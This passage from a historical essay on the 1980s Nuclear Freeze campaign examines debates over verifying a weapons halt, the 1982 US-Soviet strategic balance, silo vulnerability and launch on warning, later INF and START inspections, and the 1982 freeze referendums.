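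Some on the left were more hopeful. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with stimulating the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history, after Congress held up money for the first MX missiles in December 1982. But they complained that liberals should never have accepted the idea that American silos were vulnerable. Hawks had used that idea to defeat SALT II and then could not find a convincing place to put the MX. Forsberg and von Hippel also argued from the danger to silos, though they worried mostly about the threat American missiles posed to Soviet ones.

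### The defense of breadth

Campaigners believed the movement drew its power from a demand most people could accept. Harold Willens, the businessman who led the California ballot campaign, told Time that opponents would find it very hard "to sweep us into the corner as a fringe group". Some Michigan activists admitted to Fifth Estate that their ballot text was hardly radical, but defended it as a first step in political education.

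By March 1982, freeze supporters had good evidence that their campaign was reaching a wide public. At least 70 of the country's 368 Catholic bishops had spoken against the arms race or for a freeze. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which backed the proposal, had grown from ten doctors to 11,000 since 1979 and had opened 16 chapters in the South within a year. In South Dakota, which had 150 missile sites, eight city councils had passed freeze resolutions. Lens himself admitted that the churches' opposition to the arms race had made it difficult to call the peace movement pro-communist. Support from former officials such as Colby had a similar effect.

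Fifth Estate replied that activists who began with a compromise had surrendered in advance. It argued that they should demand more than they could get and leave the dealing to politicians. Forsberg had already seen how few people such demands attracted, though this can be good advice for a group that has power. The paper made a better point about the promises needed to win broad support. In the California measure, American safety was "the paramount concern", and Willens said that if the Russians refused a freeze, "the whole thing is off". Fifth Estate expected a movement that reassured voters in this way to collapse in the first international crisis.

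Lens more modestly asked the campaign to tell the bishops and admirals who supported it that it meant to abolish nuclear weapons, not to turn them away. He thought activists had a moral obligation not to conceal their goal. Forsberg had called for reductions from the start and spoke openly about eventual disarmament, but many supporters read only the petition, which asked them to agree only to a halt.

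## Whether a complete halt could be verified

Nearly every freeze resolution called for a "verifiable" halt, and the Reagan administration answered that nobody could verify one. This was largely a question of fact, though the two sides often differed over values or political tactics. American intelligence agencies had watched Soviet weapons for more than twenty years, so specialists had a fair idea of what the agencies could detect.

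In the Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), staff members Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas outlined a "model freeze" and described how the United States could monitor each part. They were much more confident about some parts than others. Their account and the Federation's later hearings suggest roughly this order, from easiest to hardest to verify: deployed missiles, flight tests, warhead tests, missile factories, fissile material, cruise missiles, and warhead assembly.

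### From missile silos to warhead plants

American satellites could count missile silos fairly easily. Weather satellites showed when the sky over a site was clear, and if one satellite's pictures contained something new, another could take a closer look. Mobile missiles were harder to count. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that monitoring them was still "a manageable task", because the Soviets could not hide a force large enough to matter without also hiding its production, support and training exercises. The Reagan administration complained that it could not target the mobile SS-20s, but it regularly published the number of launchers. It also accused the Soviets of breaking their own 1982 moratorium by finishing bases they had already begun.

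A new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights, which gave the other side many chances to observe it. Infrared satellites detected the launch. Listening posts in Turkey, Norway and western China picked up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends about its performance. Radars in Alaska and on a ship in the Pacific tracked the dummy warheads as they came down.

Telemetry was the weak point in verification. The United States lost two listening posts in Iran in 1979, and the New York Times reported Brown as saying that it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify SALT II adequately. The Soviets were also encrypting more of their signals. SALT II prohibited this only when it impeded verification, and the two governments disagreed about when it did. In SIPRI's *Technology and politics* (1985), Krass pointed out that a country could also record the data on board and recover the tape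 afterward.

A ban on all flight tests would have avoided much of this problem, because any launch would have been a violation. Allowing the occasional test firings that Garwin wanted would have reintroduced it.

To monitor underground warhead tests, seismologists had to tell explosions from earthquakes. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University explained the main method at the March 1983 hearing of the Federation of American Scientists. Seismologists compared the short waves that travel deep through the earth with the long waves that travel along its surface, because explosions and earthquakes produce them in different proportions. With stations only outside the Soviet Union, they could identify explosions down to about one kiloton in hard rock and two in soft rock. If the Soviets muffled a test by setting it off in a large cavity, the limit rose to about ten kilotons. Fifteen stations on Soviet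 soil would have lowered the limit for muffled tests to about one kiloton. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. In 1963, when the talks on a complete test ban broke down over inspections, seismologists could identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons.

During the Carter administration, Soviet negotiators had already agreed to unmanned stations on their territory and to inspections after suspicious events, though at least half the details remained open. Harold Lewis, a physicist who doubted that a freeze would help prevent war, pointed out in Physics Today (1983) that a country can always conduct a test too small for anyone to detect. He thought the important question was whether the detection limit was low enough that such a test wouldn't be worth the risk.

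Geology could also make Soviet tests appear to break the existing limit of 150 kilotons. American seismologists had learned to estimate the size of tests mainly in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the short seismic waves than at the main Soviet test sites. The Nevada formula put some Soviet tests at several times the limit. Sykes thought these estimates were wrong, and he found no violations when he used the long waves, which depend less on local geology. Each estimate was uncertain by about 50 kilotons, so a scientist would see little difference between 149 and 151, although Sykes admitted that 151 "rings a political bell". Some seismologists disagreed with him.

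The agencies also knew a good deal about Soviet factories. In 1981 intelligence officials told Congress about 134 major plants that did the final assembly of Soviet weapons, and listed 49 that produced missile equipment. Paine and Karas thought a freeze would make missile plants easier to watch, because nothing should go in or out of a closed one.

Among fissile materials, plutonium was easier to monitor than uranium. Fainberg, the Brookhaven specialist, told the March 1983 hearing that military reactors give off so much heat that satellites can check whether they have shut down. An ordinary power reactor would have to stop about every two weeks to make weapons-grade plutonium, and someone would probably notice the shutdowns. But many Soviet power reactors could refuel while running, so they would need inspectors. The Soviets would therefore have had to accept more inspection than the Americans.

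Fainberg was more worried about uranium. The enrichment plants then in general use were too large to build in secret, but centrifuge plants were about a tenth the size. He expected that in five to fifteen years lasers might enrich uranium in plants that would be rather difficult to find. Inspectors might then have to track uranium from the mines onward.

It was also hard to know how much the Soviets already had. The Federation's record of the hearing has a question mark in place of a figure for the Soviet stock of weapons-grade plutonium. Duckett had warned the previous September that establishing initial inventories might be one of the most critical problems, because the United States did not clearly understand how much material was on hand. Von Hippel's later work with krypton gas helped estimate Soviet plutonium, but it could not show how many warheads the Soviets had made from it.

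Warhead assembly was probably the hardest activity to monitor, because it takes place indoors and the product is small. In the United States, a freeze would have closed the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, part of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, and the assembly plant at Pantex, near Amarillo. Satellites could probably have shown whether the equivalent Soviet plants had closed, but they could not have ruled out a new workshop elsewhere. Steven Baker, an arms control specialist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Observer that a secret stockpile could be "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through".

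Paine and Karas answered that the Soviets would need at least two or three years to build replacement plants in secret. During that time, negotiators could agree to put all nuclear facilities and stocks under the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already inspected civilian plants in many countries. The plan was sensible if negotiators could work much faster than they had on SALT II.

Cruise missiles were also small, and many were dual-capable. Analysts could watch the bases for those deployed on land and on bombers. For those at sea, Paine and Karas proposed allowing nuclear cruise missiles only on ships and submarines that already had a nuclear role. A navy could arm the missiles only with existing warheads and would have to retire an equivalent force, such as a squadron of carrier aircraft. Their proposal therefore depended on the ban on making new warheads, which was harder to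 monitor than any other part of the freeze.

### How much certainty was enough

Verification specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty that nobody could attain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They asked whether verification was "adequate" and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". *The Verification Issue*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, explained that this was a more stringent test that emphasized on-site inspection.

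American analysts described any chance of detection below 50 percent as "low confidence", but Harold Brown thought a Soviet planner would probably consider slightly less than even odds of being caught "prohibitively high", particularly after considering how Washington would react. The Federation of American Scientists added that Moscow would suffer more from being caught cheating than from openly leaving the treaty, because cheating would anger Americans enough to resume the arms race with special force.

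Suppose American intelligence has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret warhead program, which analysts would call low confidence. The program has a 70 percent chance of escaping notice in any one year, but only about a 17 percent chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of escaping notice for five years in a row. The chance of discovery is therefore about 51 percent within two years and 83 percent within five.

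The calculation assumes that every year brings a new chance of discovery, perhaps through a defector or an accident. If the workshop is in a tunnel and its workers are all loyal, the cheater may be no more likely to be discovered in the fifth year than in the first.

How much a country could gain by cheating also mattered. Each side had some 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so 100 hidden ones would have added at most half a percent. The Federation argued that the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country, and that each side could deliver that many even after a surprise attack. On this view, a few secret warheads would have made almost no military difference.

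Fainberg went further at the March 1983 hearing, where he thought it would be hard to argue that an increase of less than 50 percent would affect the strategic balance. Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, agreed about the balance but said that thousands of extra Soviet warheads would be "more than this Senate office building would tolerate". I think both were right, because a senator could accept that the extra warheads had no military use and still be unwilling to defend a treaty that might permit them.

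That margin would have shrunk as reductions went on. If each country had only 1,000 warheads, 100 hidden ones would add 10 percent.

The administration argued that the United States, as an open society, would keep to a freeze, but that nobody could be sure the Soviet Union would. This concern had some basis. After reviewing SALT I, the Senate Intelligence Committee expected the Soviets to exploit any advantage in the provisions or ambiguities of SALT II and to continue nearly all their existing concealment. But exploiting vague wording is different from running a secret factory, so the committee's finding supports simple prohibitions at least as well as it supports the case against a freeze.

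### Whether stopping everything made cheating easier to find

Freeze supporters claimed that a total ban would be easier to verify than a partial one, partly because it needed fewer definitions. They also told the National Academies that if factories kept making battlefield weapons, the whole nuclear production chain would stay busy and extra warheads would be hard to notice. Under a total ban, any activity would be suspicious. This is a good argument for plants that intelligence agencies already knew about, but it helps less with undiscovered ones.

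Paine's main argument was that to cheat on a full freeze by adding a new missile, the Soviets would have to produce, test and deploy it in secret, and that each step would give American intelligence another chance to notice.

Fainberg calculated the odds of evading detection at two of these steps, secret production of fissile material and secret deployment. If the United States has a 95 percent chance of detecting each, a program that requires both has a 5 percent chance of getting past each check. Its chance of getting past both is one in 400, provided the two chances are independent.

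But some kinds of cheating would not require every step. The Soviets could make additional warheads from material they already had, as Fainberg and von Hippel acknowledged when Stone questioned them. They could also build more missiles of an existing type without testing a new design. Paine's argument, though strong for secret new weapons, is therefore weaker for secret copies of old ones. This suited Forsberg fairly well, because she worried most about new counterforce weapons.

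Warnke accepted the claim about total bans for testing but not for production. He told the September 1982 hearing of the Federation of American Scientists that inspectors would have to visit existing plants at least once to confirm that they had been dismantled. After that, satellites might be enough to show that the plants had not restarted. For a lasting freeze, he also wanted each side to have the right to request inspections if it had "occasion for discomfort".

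Some arms controllers who had considered SALT verifiable were more pessimistic about verifying a complete halt. They thought a ban on making warheads and small missiles might require inspections too intrusive for either government to accept.

One participant in the September hearing also said that the more a treaty covered, the more likely the United States was to detect minor cheating, and he was not sure how it would respond. It was unlikely to abandon a useful treaty over a few extra missile parts, but if it did nothing, the Soviets might try something larger. Duckett was more hopeful, saying that diplomats in the joint commission that handled SALT disputes had raised such matters very bluntly and settled them rather quickly.

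Duckett was "very confident" that over five years the United States would detect any significant change in Soviet weapons fairly early, particularly in land-based missiles. He relied partly on the Soviet habit of testing weapons fully before deploying them. He was not comfortable about a much longer period, because nobody had yet lived under a prolonged freeze and he thought engineers might find innovative ways around one, perhaps through the space program.

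Duckett's view is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which the chance of detection rises every year, because that calculation covers only a single secret program. Over a longer period, a government can also invent methods of cheating that nobody knows to look for. His answer was consistent with a five-year freeze during which the two sides negotiated reductions, but it was a reason for caution about Paine's later draft, which proposed an indefinite freeze with a review every five years.

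### What inspectors were later allowed to do

In SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985), Krass cited a count in which 6 of 9 Soviet verification proposals included intrusive measures, compared with 20 of 22 American ones. Yet many Americans in the early 1980s assumed that Moscow would never allow serious inspection. Soviet diplomats generally wanted to agree on what to ban before discussing how to check it. One of their ambassadors compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Soviet diplomats also feared, with some reason, that inspectors would identify targets for American missiles.

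American demands for inspection were not always sincere. Gerard Smith, the SALT negotiator, wrote that Nixon had told him to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on MIRVs, though Nixon must have known they would probably refuse. Colby, the former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft company Lockheed would want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

On December 8, 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) called the most dramatic nuclear reduction treaty of the Cold War. The treaty eliminated both countries' medium-range land-based missiles and provided for 13 years of on-site inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) quoted a description of the inspection system's "unparalleled intrusiveness". Inspectors checked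 the numbers each country had declared, watched crews destroy the missiles, and visited declared sites at short notice. Each country could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what came out.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk shows one advantage of a total ban. It had assembled the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. The Americans therefore had to examine the missiles leaving the plant to make sure none was an SS-20. If all missile production had stopped, they would only have needed to check that the plant was closed.

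The treaty still did not let inspectors go wherever they liked. The CIA's deputy director acknowledged in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the Soviets might be able to hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing that, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. The CIA nevertheless judged the treaty effectively verifiable, because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without detection.

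Paine and Karas had made much the same argument in 1982. The administration had objected to a freeze partly because some violations might go unseen, and it was now asking the Senate to approve a treaty with the same weakness. The administration could reply that the INF treaty was much easier to verify, since it covered only missiles and their launchers and let each country remove the warheads before destroying the missiles and keep the nuclear material.

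The START treaty, which the two countries signed in July 1991, went further by allowing inspectors to count the warheads on selected missiles, which satellites could not do. It also banned most encryption of telemetry and required both sides to exchange recordings of their flight tests, which resolved much of the earlier dispute.

The INF and START inspections covered a good part of what a freeze would have required for missiles. For nuclear cruise missiles at sea, the two governments exchanged declarations of their plans but allowed no inspections. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, and its organization has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The treaty has not come into force, however, so no country has yet used the right it gives to request an on-site inspection. Neither INF nor START stopped the production of fissile material for weapons. They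 also gave inspectors no access to warhead plants, which left Warnke's main doubt about a complete freeze unresolved.

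## Whether a halt at 1982 force levels would have been safer

Inspectors could at best have shown that both countries had stopped building weapons. Whether stopping would have made war less likely depended on what each side already had and what it was about to add. Reagan thought a halt would lock in a Soviet lead, while the campaign thought it would lock in parity. Both could cite accurate figures because the balance depended on what they counted.

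### Who was ahead

In the table below, the counts of missiles, all bombers and throw-weight come from the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the Freeze. The warhead counts come from Feiveson and von Hippel, who supported it. The heavy bomber figures come from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, which Reagan had asked to plan the future of land-based missiles. The medium-range figures come from the Freeze's critics, as reported by the National Academies.

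| Around 1982 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range land-based missiles | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missiles | 520 | 989 |
| Bombers, including medium-range types | 376 | 835 |
| Heavy bombers only | about 270 | about 150 |
| Missile throw-weight (million pounds) | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 2,152 | 5,158 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 4,656 | 2,558 |
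| Bombs and missiles on bombers | 2,570 | 313 |
| All strategic warheads | 9,378 | 8,029 |
| Medium-range missiles | none | about 600 |

The United States was well behind the Soviet Union in launchers and throw-weight but slightly ahead in strategic warheads. Robert Dean of the State Department, whose testimony Physics Today printed beside Lewis's *The freeze—deep or shallow?*, called warheads a much more relevant measure than launchers when he defended Reagan's START proposal. He also warned that the Soviets could soon catch up in warheads, which was an odd argument against a freeze because a freeze would have prevented that.

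Some of the Soviet lead came from what was counted. Most of the 835 Soviet bombers were medium-range planes, and counting only heavy bombers cuts the Soviet advantage in launchers from about 1.65 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1. The Heritage Foundation also gave the Soviets a four-to-one lead in equivalent megatons, a measure of the area the weapons could destroy, and credited the United States with 2,107. But by the yields in Feiveson and von Hippel's table, American missiles alone had about 2,130 and American bombers about 1,800 more, so the foundation seems to have left out the bombers.

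The gap in medium-range missiles was harder to dismiss, although Moscow wanted to count British and French missiles too. Freeze supporters replied that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers.

Richard Garwin, a physicist skeptical of a comprehensive freeze, told a Federation of American Scientists hearing in September 1982 that a country with enough warheads for an attack seemed to gain nothing by doubling or tripling the number.

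### The threat to the silos

The more serious worry was how many weapons, especially missiles in silos, would survive an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each Soviet warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target silo. One warhead per silo would leave 20 percent of the silos standing, and a second would leave 4 percent. Attacking all 1,052 American silos this way would take 2,104 warheads, and about 42 missiles would survive.

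The Soviets had enough warheads for this. The Pentagon believed they had, or soon would have, about 4,000 accurate ones on their SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. The 80 percent chance of destroying a silo was less certain. Feiveson and von Hippel explained that it depends mainly on how close a warhead must land to destroy the silo and on the median distance by which warheads miss. If the two distances are equal, a warhead that arrives has about an even chance of destroying the silo. By their formula, an 80 percent chance requires a median miss of two-thirds of the lethal distance.

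A Soviet warhead had to land within 300 to 340 meters of an American silo to destroy it. In 1978 the best Soviet warheads had a median miss of 315 to 425 meters, so Feiveson and von Hippel estimated that 225 to 640 silos would have survived an attack that year. The Soviets would have had to cut the median miss to between 200 and 225 meters for each warhead to have an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. Accuracy was improving quickly, so it was reasonable to worry that they would.

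The calculation also assumes that the two warheads succeed or fail independently. A shared guidance fault could make both miss, or the first explosion could destroy the second warhead as it approached. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces acknowledged that specialists did not fully understand this second effect, but still concluded that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the silos.

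Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left most American warheads intact. Feiveson and von Hippel assumed that on an ordinary day half of the missile submarines were at sea and 30 percent of the bombers were on alert, and that an attacker would destroy the other submarines and bombers. By their figures, about 2,300 warheads at sea and 770 on bombers would survive. In a crisis, with three-quarters of both forces ready, about 5,400 would survive. Only the bombers would still have to get past Soviet air defenses.

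By one estimate, the U.S. nuclear weapons that survived a Soviet surprise attack would have had a destructive power of more than 1,000 equivalent megatons, or about 2,000 if the attack came during a crisis. The Defense Department had estimated in the late 1960s that 200 equivalent megatons could destroy 72 percent of Soviet industry.

The Soviets would also have had trouble destroying the bombers and the silos in the same attack. In 1983 their submarine missiles could reach bomber bases quickly but were not accurate enough to destroy silos, while their land-based missiles took about half an hour to arrive. If they launched both at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the land-based missiles hit the silos, and the president could launch the American land-based missiles in between. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that both arrived together,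 the bombers on alert would have time to take off. The commission therefore thought the danger to the silos, taken alone, was not urgent.

### Whether anyone would try it

Paul Nitze, a veteran official who had campaigned against SALT II, worried that the Soviets could destroy the American land-based missiles and then demand that the United States leave Europe or lose its cities. In that scenario, a president who could no longer strike Soviet silos would have to give in or attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets would then attack American cities.

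Albert Carnesale, a Harvard professor who co-wrote *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, found this scenario extraordinarily unrealistic. In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he pointed out that the opening blow would put about 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil, and that the Soviets would have to expect the United States to use its remaining 10,000 or so warheads. He asked why Moscow, if it only wanted to show it was ready for nuclear war, would not attack a playground in Atlanta instead.

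The scenario depended heavily on how many people the first blow would kill. At the September 1982 hearing, Dean cited an estimate by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, and recalled its low figure as 800,000 deaths. Von Hippel replied that outside reviewers had questioned the assumptions and that the government had raised the range to between 2 and 20 million, and later higher. He did not think a country that had lost so many people would hold back its submarine missiles just because they could not hit silos. Dean answered that even 20 million deaths left open the question of how to deny the Soviets the option.

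In *Nuclear-freeze rebuttal* (1983), an exchange of letters in Physics Today, a reader named Leon Sutton offered a more plausible version in which the Soviets only threaten to attack American silos. They are winning a conventional war in Central Europe and warn that they will launch the attack if NATO uses battlefield nuclear weapons. Western leaders aren't sure whether to believe the threat, and settle on bad terms. Feiveson and von Hippel replied that the Soviet advantage in conventional forces in Central Europe was about 1.2 to 1, not the 3 to 1 Sutton had assumed, and that NATO could mount a conventional defense.

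They also thought Sutton had confirmed one of their main points, that many people wanted counterforce weapons to make nuclear threats more usable. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces openly wanted a "capability for controlled, prompt, limited attack" on hardened Soviet targets, so that Moscow would hesitate to start even a conventional war. The disagreement about silos was therefore partly about whether the United States should rely on threats to use nuclear weapons first.

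### Which side was more exposed

Von Hippel then asked Dean to compare the two forces one part at a time. A questioner had already suggested to Dean that American weapons could threaten less than half of the Soviet land-based missiles, but that the threatened missiles carried more than half of the warheads. Dean partly agreed, but said the disproportion depended on using Minuteman III, the most modern American land-based missile, against the silos, and that the Soviets could destroy 90 to 98 percent of the American land-based force. The commission later agreed with him about the Minuteman III, judging that it could seriously threaten only a small share of hardened Soviet targets.

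When asked whose submarines were more vulnerable, Dean conceded that the United States probably had better technology for hunting them, but said the practical effect was open to interpretation. He thought Soviet air defenses more than offset the American advantage in bombers. Von Hippel pointed out that a freeze would leave the United States free to improve its own air defenses. Dean objected that the country had no air defense system, and von Hippel replied that it could have one if it wanted.

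Von Hippel had the stronger argument. About two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads were in silos, compared with less than a quarter of American ones. On an ordinary day, only 15 percent of Soviet missile submarines were at sea and no Soviet bombers were on alert. By the same method as before, fewer than 400 Soviet warheads outside the silos would have survived a surprise attack, compared with about 3,100 American ones.

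The Soviet silos were also more tempting targets than the American ones. An attacker would use two warheads to destroy an SS-18 carrying ten, while a Soviet attack on the American silos would use about one warhead for each warhead it destroyed.

### Ten minutes to decide

This difference was central to the Freeze's argument about safety. The administration was planning at least 1,000 accurate warheads on the MX, thousands more on Trident II and cruise missiles, and 108 Pershing IIs that could reach key targets in the western Soviet Union within ten minutes. Feiveson and von Hippel argued that Soviet leaders who expected to lose their silos might adopt launch on warning, the danger Carter had described to Congress, or even strike first in a crisis.

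Some evidence suggested that Moscow was considering launching its missiles on warning of an attack. In July 1982 the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, wrote in Pravda that with modern detection systems and ready forces, his country would not suffer a crippling blow. Herbert York, the former weapons laboratory director, had already said that under such a system in the United States, either a machine would decide whether doomsday had come, or "a preprogrammed President" would carry out orders that an analyst had written years earlier.

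Supporters of counterforce weapons said the United States would use them only after a Soviet first strike, to destroy the missiles Moscow had held back. Garwin and von Hippel both thought this was unlikely to work. A government that had just started a nuclear war would expect retaliation and keep its remaining missiles ready to launch, so the American warheads would hit empty silos. If accurate warheads were mainly useful to the side that fired first, Soviet planners had good reason to fear them.

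The commission replied, correctly, that 100 MX missiles would not be enough to attack every Soviet silo. But with two warheads per silo, they could target 500 silos. Feiveson and von Hippel's table implies that the 500 silos with the most warheads held about 70 percent of the warheads on Soviet land-based missiles.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) added that Trident II would eventually endanger the United States too. The Soviets had copied American multiple warheads within a few years, and the Federation expected them to copy accurate submarine missiles. The Soviets could then attack silos and bomber bases at the same time, with ten minutes' warning, which would remove the timing problem that protected both. The paper proposed that both countries stop building new types of ballistic missile.

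Launching on warning was already dangerous with the weapons of 1982. On September 26, 1983, before any Pershing II had reached West Germany, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A freeze would have kept decision time from getting shorter, but it would have left both countries with thousands of missiles that could be launched within minutes.

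### New weapons that might have been safer

Some critics of the Freeze accepted that the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces but still thought it would preserve the wrong weapons. A halt would have kept missiles with many warheads in fixed silos, the arrangement that gave the greatest advantage to whichever side fired first.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces proposed gradually replacing land-based missiles that carried several warheads with a small missile that carried one. The new missile would weigh about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX, and might move around military bases in hardened vehicles.

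Putting one warhead on each missile makes a first strike less advantageous. If, as assumed earlier, each attacking warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker facing 1,000 warheads on 100 MX missiles can aim two warheads at each silo and expect to destroy 960 warheads using only 200. If each of the 1,000 warheads has its own missile and silo, the attacker must use 2,000 to destroy the same 960, more than twice as many as it destroys. If the missiles are mobile, the attacker would have to find the launchers or bombard large areas.

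This was the best argument against stopping all new weapons, and it did not depend on a Soviet lead. But the commission paired the small missile with 100 MXs in existing Minuteman silos, which would have made those silos better targets. Carnesale, who had testified for a similar plan, admitted that MXs in silos would reduce stability. He thought the reduction would be very small, since the MXs would carry only about 1,000 of some 12,000 American warheads, and that the bargaining leverage and show of resolve justified it. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the commission's findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more."

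The Federation of American Scientists was skeptical of the small missile too. The missile would be mobile and therefore hard to count, and the United States would gain little unless the Soviets also gave up their large missiles. Harold Brown, the former defense secretary, thought it would need limits on Soviet warheads to be safe from attack. The Federation also asked why the United States should spend tens of billions of dollars on the missile if, as the commission now said, land-based missiles did not have to be invulnerable by themselves.

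The commission did not expect the small missile to be ready until the early 1990s. A five-year freeze beginning in 1983 would have delayed its flight tests but would not have kept a finished weapon out of service. A freeze of ten years or more would have delayed the missile much more.

Harold Lewis, the physicist who wrote against the Freeze in Physics Today, preferred to protect some of the silos with non-nuclear interceptors. The Freeze would have allowed this, though Feiveson and von Hippel warned that defending silos could lead to the end of the treaty limiting missile defenses. Lewis thought that wars came from conflicts between nations, and that a freeze would have little effect on them.

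### Defenses that would not have stopped

The Freeze left out conventional air defenses and anti-submarine weapons, so its critics said the Soviets would keep improving both while American forces stood still, until American bombers could not get through and American submarines were no longer safe. The critics particularly wanted the Trident II missile because its longer range would give submarines more ocean to hide in.

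Feiveson and von Hippel conceded the point about bombers. Freeze supporters told the National Academies that better jamming would help, but nobody could be confident that a B-52 would still get past Soviet defenses after twenty years of improvements.

The argument that the Freeze would endanger submarines was weaker. It allowed a country to replace old submarines with quieter ones, and existing missiles had a long range. Paul Warnke, the former SALT negotiator, told the hearing that with Trident I's range of 4,000 nautical miles, nothing "outside of science fiction" threatened the American submarines. Rear Admiral William Williams, who directed the Navy's nuclear warfare division, said range was not the reason the Navy was asking for Trident II. The commission expected submarines in the open ocean to remain hard to find for a long time.

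The United States was also ahead in anti-submarine warfare. If a freeze did not cover it, the Soviets had more to lose, because their submarines were noisier and fewer were at sea.

Freeze supporters also argued that without tests, governments would lose confidence in a first strike well before they stopped fearing retaliation, because the prospect of even a few weapons getting through would deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, had written that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history." The argument holds for a freeze of five or ten years. Over several decades, a government might begin to doubt its own deterrent, particularly if the other side's defenses kept improving.

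### What the two countries later deployed

Reagan endorsed the commission's plan for 100 MX missiles in April 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983). Congress stopped the deployment at 50, and the Air Force had put them all in old Minuteman silos in Wyoming by the end of 1988. The United States also built 100 B-1 bombers, and it deployed 108 Pershing IIs and about 300 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe before the INF treaty eliminated both types of missile. The Trident II missile entered service in 1990 and is still on American submarines.

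The United States tested the small single-warhead missile in flight but cancelled it in 1992, so it never deployed the new weapon with the best claim to reduce the danger. The Soviet Union deployed its own single-warhead missile, the mobile SS-25, in 1985 and had about 300 by 1991. These missiles were much harder to destroy than those in silos, so they probably made Soviet leaders less likely to fire on warning. A freeze in 1982 would have prevented both the SS-25 and the SS-24, a new Soviet missile with ten warheads.

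The absence of a nuclear war after the deployments is very weak evidence about whether a halt would have been safer. Suppose the yearly risk of war was 1 percent with the new weapons and would have been half that under a freeze. Ten years without a war would then have been likely either way, with a chance of about 90 percent with the new weapons and 95 percent under a freeze.

The United States later moved to single-warhead land-based missiles without building a new one. It retired its last MX in 2005, and by 2014 the Air Force had removed all but one warhead from each remaining Minuteman III, a missile it had first deployed in 1970.

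## What voters and Congress did with the proposal

People voted yes or no on the Freeze after reading a sentence or two on a ballot or town meeting agenda. Few had calculated how many missile silos would survive an attack. Members of Congress faced a harder choice because they also voted each year on the weapons that a freeze would stop.

### Town meetings, polls and a rally

Voters first approved a freeze in November 1980, in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts, by about three to two. Wittner reports that it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. In *Calling to Halt*, the historian Bradford Martin describes volunteers who collected signatures at supermarkets, then spent the summer and fall holding house meetings and showing films. In March 1981, sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures.

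A year later, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze. It lost by one vote in Northfield. In Cornwall, it was on the agenda between proposals for a new firehouse furnace and land for a parking lot.

Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution on March 10, 1982, together with two Massachusetts representatives, the Democrat Edward Markey and the Republican Silvio Conte. Forsberg and her colleagues brought the press a map with a dot for every major local freeze center. Reporters, who had ignored the campaign for two years, now covered it heavily.

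In an AP/NBC poll reported on April 6, 74 percent of respondents favored a verifiable bilateral freeze and 18 percent opposed it. Five polls taken in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against. A New York Times/CBS poll also showed 72 percent in favor, but Martin notes that the numbers roughly reversed if a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage. Most people apparently wanted a freeze only if it was fair, and Reagan was telling them that this one would not be.

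On June 12, while the United Nations held a special session on disarmament, marchers walked from its headquarters to Central Park. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000 and Wittner at nearly a million. By either estimate, it was the largest protest rally the country had seen. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions.

### Counting the ballots

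On November 2, 1982, nine states, the District of Columbia, and several large cities, including Chicago and Denver, voted on the Freeze. The measures reached almost a third of the country's voters, according to Time's *Despite ballot-box appeal, the antinuke movement is worried*.

Accounts differ on how many freeze referendums passed. By the campaign's own count, the freeze won in eight states, the District of Columbia, and 29 cities and counties (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). An Oregon organizer said it passed in eight of nine states and 28 of 30 localities (Matassa, 1982, *Oregon awaits the freeze*). Wittner and *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) report that it passed in nine of ten states and 34 of 37 localities. Lowenthal and Freedman count only 28 state and local measures, of which 25 passed, as do the National Academies.

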